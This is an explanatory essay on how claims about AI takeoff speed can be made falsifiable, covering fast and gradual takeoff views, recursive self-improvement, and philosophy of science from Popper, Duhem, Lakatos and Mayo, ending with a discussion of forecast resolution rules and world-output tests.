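# What makes a claim about AI takeoff falsifiable, and why asserting a view without argument does not settle a disagreement

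## What takeoff claims say, and the difference between asserting, arguing and predicting

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think this period will be short and abrupt, while those who expect a gradual one think it will take years and have large, visible effects along the way. Sceptics doubt that AI will surpass human ability in this way at all, or doubt the usual explanation of how it would. A gradual takeoff would give governments and companies time to test weaker systems and respond to what they find, but they would have to do most of their preparation before a fast one began.

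The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this as a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, and that model takes on an even larger share of the work.

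### Separate claims under one word

People use "takeoff will be fast" to make several claims, and someone can accept one of them and reject the others.

The usual terms for AI takeoff blur the difference between when it begins and how long it lasts. The LessWrong essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* complains that newcomers hear "slow takeoff" as "a long time from now". A commenter there gives an example in which training a superintelligent system takes 10^34 computing operations and training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. Both thresholds could be reached far in the future but only a year apart, in which case takeoff would be late but short.

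Writers measure the duration of takeoff between different points. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to AI vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He called takeoff fast if this took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Tom Davidson, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate 100%. Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so a forecast of ten years by Davidson's measure and one of three days by Bostrom's could both be right about the same future.

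Smoothness is another property of takeoff. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander discusses in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His is the best-known gradualist view, and many people call it "slow takeoff". But world output now doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would already be an upheaval. A smooth takeoff may even finish earlier than an abrupt one, because moderately good AI would already be helping to build its successors, whereas in an abrupt takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end.

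Takeoff claims also differ on whether one project gets far ahead of everyone else. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists this under "polarity", separately from speed and continuity. The economist Robin Hanson's position illustrates why it should be separate. He has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months, but also that no single project would outrun the rest of the world.

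The cause of takeoff is a separate question too. Developers might reach superintelligence by adding computing power, with AI contributing little to the research. Or AI might do most of the research while progress stays modest because something else limits it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes six steps: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He insists that evidence for an early step is not yet evidence for a later one. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in *Iron Makes Iron*. He points out that researchers have long used AI to improve AI, which is very different from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. Ball opposes giving AI that control.

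What superintelligence would do to the world is a further claim. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the outlook common among AI safety researchers into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that these systems will transform the world very soon after. Many people accept some version of the first claim but not the third.

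### From Good to the present dispute

The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would probably soon outstrip human powers (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the famous version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything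 again. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in 2008, and Yudkowsky and Christiano debated it again in 2021.

In November 2026 the dispute moved from blogs to company data. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the evaluation group METR reported that the company was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast of fully automated AI research to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Others were unpersuaded. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, had found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important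 Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the fast-takeoff forecasts imply. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already set out a rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI is a transformative technology of the same general kind as electricity or the internet.

### One sentence, three uses

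Someone who says "takeoff will be fast" without giving a reason is making an assertion. The listener learns what the speaker believes. If the speaker has a good record, the listener may also learn something about AI, but can't yet examine why anyone should believe the claim.

Neither emphasis nor the number of people who agree turns an assertion into an argument. Good's "unquestionably" shows how sure he was, but his reasons are all in the sentences around it. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Those experts may well have had excellent reasons, but a reader who has only the count learns only that most of them think this could happen.

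An argument is a conclusion together with premises offered as reasons to accept it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's reasoning in this form. In slightly plainer words:

1. There will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI far more intelligent still, as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
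3. So there will be AI of that far higher kind.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Chalmers supports as Good did. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, the machine it designs will be more intelligent than it is, and the same reasoning applies to each later machine.

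Chalmers says that writing the argument out like this lets opponents see what they must deny and what they would have to accept as a result. One critic might deny that "intelligence" names a single quantity on which systems can be compared. Another might grant that but hold that each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that progress gradually stops.

The argument's conclusion does not specify a speed. Chalmers adds one by saying that each stage will come "soon after" the one before, but he defines "soon after" as within decades, so a gradualist could accept every step. Concluding that takeoff will be fast requires another premise about its rate.

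Yudkowsky supplied one in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do that work, faster computers make for faster researchers, who get through two years' worth of work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The waiting times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches four years and never exceeds it. More generally, if the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then the total for any number of doublings stays below

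T / (1 − r), provided r is less than 1.

With T = 2, the limit is four years if r = ½ and twenty if r = 0.9. If r = 1, the doublings continue every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth with no explosion. Chalmers notes that physics would stop the series well short of infinity. In this simple model, the same feedback loop can produce a fast takeoff, a gradual one or no explosion, so the disagreement is entirely about r. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and real AI research depends on much more than processor speed. Still, a critic of this argument knows exactly which number to dispute, unlike a critic of the bare claim "takeoff will be fast".

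Sceptics can argue in the same way. Narayanan reasons that humans will remain a bottleneck even when AI performs every task, because people can hand work to AI only once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task, and the work between tasks is essential but hard to formalise. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the second premise by asking why AI could not also learn the work between tasks.

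A prediction is a statement, made in advance, of what people will observe if a view is right. On the fast-takeoff side, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. That is hard to check, because it depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face, but the forecast has a date, so a skeptic can compare it with what has happened by January 2028. Narayanan predicts that automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs will not lead to any kind of discontinuity. This prediction has a condition instead of a date, and "discontinuity" would need a number before two people could be sure of agreeing on the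 result.

A prediction lets other people check a view but doesn't give them a reason to hold it. If someone picked the year 2027 at random, their prediction could be checked in exactly the same way as the one by Lifland and colleagues. But Lifland and colleagues also publish extrapolations alongside their forecast. One extends the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line and reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Another extends AI companies' own reports of how much AI boosts their staff and reaches it in mid-2028. These extrapolations are premises that a reader can reject today, without waiting to see whether the forecast comes true.

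It is just as common for an argument to give a reason without naming a way to check it. Good argued that if people build an ultraintelligent machine, it will design better machines and an intelligence explosion will follow. That argument is conditional and includes no date. But Good also wrote, in a sentence reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth, that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counted against Good's timing but not against the conditional, because its condition had not yet been met. Readers confuse the prediction with the argument if they treat the missed date as a refutation of the intelligence explosion, or the argument's elegance as support for the date.

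### What "falsifiable" means

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out at least one observation that people could make. Readers can therefore judge whether a claim is falsifiable before anyone knows whether it is true.

"Takeoff will be fast" excludes almost nothing if it doesn't specify a start, an end or a length. Whatever happens in the next ten years, a defender can reply that takeoff has not begun. A more specific claim, using Davidson's two endpoints, is that AI will go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100% in under three years. This would be false if AI passed 20% and four years later had reached only 60%. The claim is falsifiable even though it has no calendar date and nobody can test it until AI crosses the 20% line.

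A falsifiable claim can still be wrong, as Yudkowsky was when he predicted in a 1996 essay that a singularity would occur by 2021. But a definite claim can be checked afterwards. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, contained many dated numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) were able to calculate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

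Exceptions can make a claim unfalsifiable if they are defined too broadly. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he recognizes that if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, this would mean only that it will come unless it doesn't. So he restricts the word to whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention. It would still count against his conclusion if peaceful, willing and well-funded researchers had human-level AI for a century and got no further.

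An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful and true. For example, "AI will some day far exceed human ability" has no deadline, so no amount of waiting could show it to be wrong. Yet everyone understands it, it may well be true, and if it is, people could one day see it happen. Governments might reasonably plan around it. Until it happens, though, anyone who wants a doubter to accept it has to give reasons.

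## How to tell whether a claim could be proved wrong

The first question to ask about a takeoff claim is what it rules out. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this question. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, divides all conceivable reports of particular events into those a theory permits and those it prohibits. He calls the prohibited reports the theory's "potential falsifiers", and a theory is falsifiable if it has any. "All swans are white" prohibits the report that there is a black swan on the lake this morning. It permits the report that the lake has no swans, so an empty lake does not refute it.

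One claim is that AI will go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100% in under three years. If AI never reaches 20%, that would not refute the claim, but its defenders could not count it as a success either.

Some claims rule out more than others. Quinton (1967), in *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)*, compares "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" with "all planets move in ellipses". Anything that refutes the statement about planets also refutes the broader one, but a comet on some other path would refute only the broader one. Similarly, a five-year takeoff would refute the claim that takeoff will last under three years, but not the claim that it will last under ten. The three-year claim is more informative and therefore less likely to be true. Popper wanted scientists to prefer the bolder claim and then try hard to refute it, but someone who has to plan for takeoff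 may reasonably prefer the claim that is more likely to be true.

### Deadlines and probabilities

Whether anyone could refute a claim about takeoff depends largely on its logical form.

| Claim | What would prove it false | What would prove it true |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff will happen some day | No amount of waiting | A takeoff |
| Takeoff will never happen | A takeoff | No amount of waiting |
| There will be no takeoff before 2030 | A takeoff before 2030 | Reaching 2030 without one |
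| Takeoff will happen before 2030 | Reaching 2030 without one | A takeoff before 2030 |
| Takeoff before 2030 is 70% likely | Neither outcome | Neither outcome |

"Takeoff will happen some day" can't be proved wrong by waiting, because there are always more future times to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as a similar case, because after a failed search in one place there could still be unicorns somewhere else. "Takeoff will never happen" is a claim about all times, so a single takeoff would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that laws of nature have this form too, with the conservation of energy amounting to "there is no perpetual motion machine".

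A sceptic who says superintelligence will "never" arrive has made a falsifiable claim, but a believer who says it will arrive "some day" has not, even if both have thought equally hard about AI. The difference comes from how the claims are worded, and a deadline removes it. If they disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030, either could be proved wrong by then. Adding a condition without a deadline doesn't make the believer's claim falsifiable. Someone who says "Once AI matches the best human researchers, superintelligence will eventually follow" has given a starting point, but could still wait for ever after AI reaches it.

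If a forecaster gives takeoff by 2030 a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they can truthfully reply that they gave this outcome a 30% chance. Even a long run of results can't strictly refute a statement about probability, as Quinton notes. Suppose a forecaster calls each of 20 unrelated events 70% likely and none of them happens. If 70% was the right figure, the chance of this was 0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion. Nobody would go on trusting the forecaster, but logic alone doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. People have to decide to treat such an improbable result as a refutation. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo writes in *Severe Testing* (2025) that falsification is "nearly always statistical", meaning that scientists reject a hypothesis after a result that it made very improbable.

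Popper also distinguished falsifiability, a matter of logic, from falsification, which scientists do in practice. One black swan logically contradicts the claim that all swans are white, but the observer may have made a mistake, so Popper wanted an effect that other people could reproduce before anyone called a theory falsified. Takeoff would happen only once, but many takeoff claims imply something about the years beforehand, such as how fast AI research is going, which several groups can measure more than once. A surprising figure from one company should therefore count for less than the same figure from three.

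### What else a prediction depends on

In the simplest picture of a test, a theory implies that people will observe something, they don't observe it, and so the theory is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that physics almost never works so simply. To predict what an instrument will show, a physicist needs the theory in question and many others besides, including theories about the instrument. The real pattern is:

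If hypothesis H and assumptions A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all true, then outcome O will happen. O did not happen, so at least one of H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ is false.

Here H is the theory the physicist wants to test, O is the predicted observation, and the A's are auxiliary assumptions, the further beliefs needed to get from the theory to the prediction. The result shows that H or at least one of the A's is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

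Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrates this with an experiment on light. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault tested this and found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought that such a result would conclusively refute the projectile theory. Duhem disagreed, because Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. He was sure that physicists could have built a different projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had tried. Einstein proposed particles of light again in 1905, although they were very unlike Newton's.

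Duhem was writing about groups of hypotheses in physics. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further, and thought that the group includes everything we believe, even mathematics and logic, so that a person could keep any one belief by changing enough of the others. People often combine the two views as "the Duhem–Quine thesis", but Gillies's *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century* treats them as separate theses. A reader of takeoff forecasts needs only Duhem's more modest one.

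Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster predicts that AI progress at the leading companies will run at three times its 2025 pace by the end of 2028. The forecaster's theory is that AI systems able to do most research tasks will greatly speed up research. To get a number and a date from this theory, the forecaster also assumes that AI will have that ability by 2027, that companies can buy enough chips to run these systems, that no government stops them, and that the chosen measure tracks progress. At the end of 2028, the pace is only 1.3 times that of 2025. The forecaster says that the theory is fine and blames a chip shortage.

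This excuse is logically possible, and it may even be correct. Duhem offered no rule for deciding whether to give up the theory or an assumption. As the philosopher Milena Ivanova explains, he thought that scientists must in the end rely on their intuition. That doesn't much help someone who distrusts the forecaster's intuition. An excuse is much more believable if it is based on an assumption that the forecaster listed at the start, rather than one that nobody mentioned until the forecast had failed. Lifland and colleagues stated one such assumption when they made their forecast for 2027 conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The drawback is that each condition adds to the futures in which the forecast can't fail.

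A forecaster who blames a chip shortage for holding highly automated research to 1.3 times its old pace also concedes that progress depends heavily on chips as well as on researchers. Gradualists often argue from this premise. The forecaster can still hold that AI speeds up research, but now has to explain why chips won't also limit the progress predicted in the next forecast.

### When a repair is legitimate

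Popper allowed scientists to add an auxiliary hypothesis to a theory in trouble, but only if the new combination was easier to refute than the old one. His model of a good addition was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, the rule that no two electrons can share the same quantum state. His example of a bad one was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shrink in the direction they move. He thought this only reconciled an older theory with an experiment that had contradicted it, and had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later showed that it did have some, so a repair can seem less testable than it is until someone works out its consequences.

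In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970) turned Popper's rule into a test of the whole series of versions that a theory goes through as its defenders repair it. The series is "theoretically progressive" if each new version predicts some novel fact, meaning one that seemed improbable or even impossible given what people believed before. It is also "empirically progressive" if some of those predictions come true. Otherwise the series is "degenerating".

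Urbain Le Verrier twice tried to reconcile Newton's theory with a planet's unexpected orbit by proposing an unknown planet, and both proposals were legitimate because each gave astronomers a place to look. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be to explain this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune very near that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, close to the sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for decades, but it wasn't there, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

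The chip shortage explanation needs to predict something new, as the explanation of Uranus's orbit predicted Neptune. The 2028 shortage itself doesn't count, because the forecaster already knew about it. But if chips were the obstacle, companies that had stockpiled them should have sped up more than companies that hadn't, and the pace should rise sharply within about a year of supplies recovering. Someone could check the first prediction immediately and the second later. If both are true, the revised theory is better supported than the original. If chips become plentiful, the pace stays at 1.3 and the forecaster then blames an electricity shortage, the series of theories is degenerating. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, made this complaint about Marxists, who in his view had explained every failed prediction with a hypothesis "cooked up after the event".

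Sceptics and gradualists also need to repair their claims when predictions fail. A sceptic might predict that AI won't be able to complete a month-long research project by 2028. If it does, the sceptic may say that the project was unusually well specified. That repair is fair if the sceptic also predicts that AI will fail at vaguer projects of the same length, and it does. A gradualist might predict large economic effects before AI takes over most AI research. If those effects don't come first, the gradualist may say that businesses were slow to adopt the technology, but should then expect larger effects in the industries that adopted it early.

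Lakatos thought a new research programme might need decades to produce successful predictions, and that it was not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as its record remained public. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one following this advice would ever have to give up a programme. The objection matters especially for claims about takeoff, because a fast takeoff could be over long before those decades had passed. A forecaster who repairs a claim can answer the objection by setting a deadline for the repaired claim.

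### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

A falsifiable claim may survive for years because nobody has tried very hard to refute it. Mayo (2019) addresses this problem in *Severe Testing* with the idea of a severe test, which a claim passes only if the result agrees with it and the test would probably have refuted it had it been false.

Suppose a believer in fast takeoff predicts that AI benchmark scores will rise next year, and they do. Gradualists and most sceptics expected this too. The prediction would almost certainly have come true even if the believer were wrong about fast takeoff, so it tested very little. A prediction that AI progress will run at three times its earlier pace by the end of 2028 is a much harder test. If there is only a 5% chance of that without a fast takeoff on the way, a mistaken believer has a 95% chance of being proved wrong. A sceptic who predicts every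 January that there will be no intelligence explosion that year is also taking an easy test, since most believers in one don't expect it within twelve months either.

The severity of a test also depends on how the analyst chose the evidence. Suppose an analyst looks through 40 unrelated charts of AI progress for a sudden upward bend and publishes the one that has it. If each chart had a 5% chance of showing such a bend by luck, the chance of finding at least one was 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. The published chart looks the same as if the analyst had picked it in advance, but it is far weaker evidence of acceleration. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to ask how many other charts the analyst looked at.

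### Comparing a claim with its rival

Since both sides expected benchmark scores to rise, the rise couldn't help anyone choose between them. To find out how far an observation favours a claim, someone has to name a rival and ask how probable the observation was on each view. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. It connects what people thought before the observation with what they should think afterwards:

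new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the rival is true)

Suppose that takeoff must be either fast or gradual, and that someone thinks the two are equally likely. Some observation is 90% likely if takeoff is fast and 30% likely if it is gradual. If the observation occurs, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so the odds of a fast takeoff go from 1:1 to 3:1 and its probability rises from 50% to 75%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 imaginary futures, 50 have a fast takeoff, and 45 of those include the observation. The other 50 have a gradual takeoff, and 15 of those include it. So 45 of the 60 futures with the observation, or 75%, have a fast takeoff.

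If the observation doesn't happen, the ratio is 10 ÷ 70, or one seventh, and the probability of a fast takeoff falls to 12.5%. If the observation supports a view, its absence is evidence against that view. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is 50% again (0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5%). So a person who is sure that next year's evidence will make them more confident has made a mistake or should already be more confident.

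The ratio doesn't depend on the probability people start with. A doubter who gave fast takeoff a 10% chance would move from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. The doubter and the person now at 75% agree on how strongly the observation supports fast takeoff. They still disagree about takeoff because they started with different probabilities.

An observation doesn't support a view over its rival if both made it equally likely, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. This is often true of vague views, although their defenders may not notice. Someone who would say "that is just what I expected" about any of five possible speeds of progress is in effect giving each a high probability, say 90%. But only one of the five can happen, so the probabilities have to add up to 100%, and a view that fits all five equally well can give each only 20%. Whichever speed occurs, that view will lose support relative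 to any rival that gave the speed more than 20%, and gain support only relative to rivals that gave it less.

Likelihood ratios also apply to claims that no outcome strictly refutes. Suppose that one forecaster gives takeoff by 2030 a 70% chance and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift by a factor of three in favour of the second forecaster, who gave that outcome a 90% chance when the first gave it 30%. Even "takeoff will happen some day" can become less likely over time if its defender attaches numbers to it. If the chance is 5% in each year that begins without a takeoff, then 20 years without one have a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%, compared with 100% on the view that takeoff will never happen. Someone who began with even odds should now think "some day" about 26% likely. A defender who won't give a yearly figure avoids this drop, but then only takeoff itself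 can support the claim.

Mayo warns that a claim can be poorly tested even when the likelihood ratio strongly favours it. In an example she takes from her opponents, someone sees a single white swan. This is impossible if all swans are black and 90% likely if nine swans in ten are white, so the ratio in favour of "90% are white" is infinite. But these two hypotheses leave out most of the possibilities, and one swan hardly shows that the figure is 90% rather than 50% or 99%.

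People make this mistake about takeoff when they compare a fast takeoff only with no takeoff. Suppose AI begins to do most of the coding at AI companies, and this was 90% likely on both the fast and gradual views but 5% likely on the view that there will be no takeoff. This evidence favors fast takeoff over no takeoff by 18 to 1. But if all three views started at a probability of one third, the fast and gradual views are now at about 49% each, and the evidence doesn't favor either over the other.

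Mayo also worries about views that people invent after the event. Anyone can propose that things had to turn out exactly as they did, which gives the observation a probability of 100%. The likelihood ratio will favour this proposal over every honest forecast, because the calculation does not depend on when someone thought of it. Bayesians, who measure belief with probabilities, can reply that such a view deserves a very low probability to begin with. Mayo would rather they report how severe the test was alongside the ratio. A forecaster can satisfy both sides by writing down the 90% and the 30% before anyone has seen the result.

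### One theory or two

A complaint on internet forums that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable led to a dispute over whether a single theory can be unfalsifiable at all. One participant replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, which are falsifiable relative to each other if some observation that people could expect to make would shift their confidence from one to the other. On this definition the relation is symmetric, so if nothing before the catastrophe would distinguish the pessimists' view from the optimists', the two views are equally unfalsifiable.

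He illustrated this with a dog in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog also predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. That is a risky prediction if their opponents think the fire will go out. If their opponents agree the fire will grow but think the dog will somehow survive, the two sides expect the same things until the end, and neither can fairly accuse the other of avoiding tests. He also pointed out that some respected theories in cosmology give a tiny probability to almost any observation, so strictly speaking nothing could contradict them. Scientists still test them by comparing them with other theories.

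Another participant defended the ordinary definition, in which a theory is falsifiable if some observation would contradict it. He used the claims that Jesus will come again and that Jesus will not. If Jesus came tomorrow, this would refute the second claim, but no finite number of days without him would refute the first. A symmetric definition hides this difference. He suggested calling two theories "indistinguishable" if they lead people to expect the same observations. A cosmological theory will rule things out in the usual way if the theorist adds the background assumption that our observations are not freak accidents.

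Philosophers of science similarly disagree about whether refuting a theory requires a rival theory. Popper's definition mentions only one theory and the reports that contradict it. For Lakatos there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", so a refutation always involves at least two theories. Mayo's view is somewhere between the two. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on her blog, explains that severe testing considers alternative hypotheses but is not a comparative method. Beating one chosen rival isn't enough, because a claim has to survive a search for all the ways it could be false.

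The forum participants were mostly describing two different properties, and a takeoff claim can have either without the other. One is falsifiability in Popper's sense, which means that an observation could prove the claim wrong. The other is whether an observation could decide between the claim and a rival claim. "AI will keep improving through 2027" is falsifiable, but it can't help anyone choose between fast and gradual takeoff, since both sides believe it. "Takeoff will happen some day" is not falsifiable, but a takeoff would show that it was right and that "takeoff will never happen" was wrong.

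Under the symmetric definition, an observation that tests one view also tests its rival, but one view may risk more than the other. Suppose that a bold view gives 90% to one of five possible speeds of progress and 2.5% to each of the others, while its rival gives 20% to all five. If the favoured speed occurs, the odds of the bold view relative to its rival rise by a factor of 4.5. If any other speed occurs, they fall by a factor of eight. The participant who defended symmetry was right that two views with identical expectations share the blame for being untestable, but he was wrong if he meant that two views with different expectations always risk the same amount.

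### Laudan's objection

Popper wanted falsifiability to separate science from everything else, which philosophers call the demarcation problem. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in a 1983 essay, "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem", that neither falsifiability nor any other criterion can do this. Popper's criterion counts too much as science, because a theory with testable consequences is falsifiable even when those consequences are obviously false, as with the theory that the earth is flat. It also excludes reasonable statements of the form "there is such a thing somewhere", which scientists make all the time. Laudan concluded that "unscientific" and "pseudoscience" mostly express disapproval, and that people should ask instead how good the evidence for a claim is.

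Popper partly answered this by applying his criterion to how people treat a theory, not just to the form of its sentences. A flat-earther who explains away every photograph from space is breaking the rules of science, even if the original claim could be refuted. Other philosophers have tried to rescue the distinction between science and pseudoscience in different ways. Pigliucci's reply to Laudan points out that they are still debating the question, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a revival of interest in it after a volume of responses to Laudan's essay.

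We can judge a claim about takeoff without settling that debate. Laudan objects to using falsifiability to make a whole theory respectable. His objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses fast takeoff as "not science", or who thinks a forecast deserves belief because it has a date. "AI will automate all cognitive work by next Tuesday" is falsifiable, but nobody should believe it. Still, Laudan's own question, how good the evidence is, can't be answered for a claim that fits whatever happens. Testing a claim requires identifying an observation that would be less likely if the claim were true, and then checking whether it occurs.

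## How to turn a takeoff claim into a question with an answer

Two people can agree on which observation would count against a takeoff claim and still quarrel later about whether it happened. Forecasters guard against this with a resolution rule, a written rule that fixes which measurement, threshold, date and judge will decide the question. For the claim that AI will soon make AI research much faster, a rule might read:

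> By 31 December 2028, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a named set of tests will have fallen at least tenfold within a single twelve-month period. An outside evaluator will run the tests and decide whether this has happened. The question is void if the leading AI companies stop training new models for 90 days or more under an agreement.

### The parts of a resolution rule

The quantity is the easiest part of a claim to get wrong. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code, or whether throwaway scripts counted. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out a deeper problem, which is that even a clear answer about the share of code would be weak evidence about the speed of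 research. By late 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, yet staff thought it made them only 20–40% faster.

Any threshold produces near misses. If the computing power in the rule above fell ninefold instead of tenfold, the answer would be no, although the world would look much the same. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving separate probabilities for fivefold, tenfold and twentyfold falls. Dates also need to be exact, since "early 2027" could end in April or in June.

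The data source and the judge matter most when the evidence is private. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish about its estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A question with METR as its judge would still have had an answer, but one that depended on published figures might not have, so a careful rule names a second source in case the first becomes unavailable.

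Forecasters also have to specify what voids the question. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Amodei had already asked the leading companies to slow down, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If those companies train somewhat less in 2027 and the forecast fails, people will disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial. It would be easier to tell whether an agreement had halted training for 90 days. A clause that voided the question "if progress slows" would excuse every failure. Forecasters can also extend the deadline by the length of a pause instead of voiding the question.

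### World output as the test

Christiano proposed the best-known test of takeoff speed in a 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Bostrom's categories of minutes, months and decades have no such rule. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) notes that writers are generally vague about what would show that a takeoff had occurred.

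Any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it doubles, so a takeoff counts as slow only if the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same test to history at every scale, looking for times when output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years. It found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and the other between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. Records from those times are sparse, but they suggest that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented.

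The test uses estimates of world output that economists already publish, and it doesn't require anyone to define intelligence. But it can give odd results. If output rises from 100 to 190 over four years and then doubles in the fifth, takeoff counts as fast. If output reaches 200 instead of 190 before doubling again, takeoff counts as slow, though people living through it could hardly tell the difference.

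*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI can also produce a sudden jump in output, because AI has little effect on the total while it is a small part of the economy. If an AI sector starts at 0.05% of world output and grows twentyfold every year while everything else grows by 3%, total output grows by 4% in the first year and 21% in the second, then quadruples in the third. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

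Prices complicate the measurement further, because a huge difference in AI can make only a small difference to measured output. If AI cut the price of half of all goods to a tenth and left other prices unchanged, a fixed budget would buy about 1.8 times as much. If it cut the price of the same half to a ten-thousandth, the budget would buy about twice as much as it did originally.

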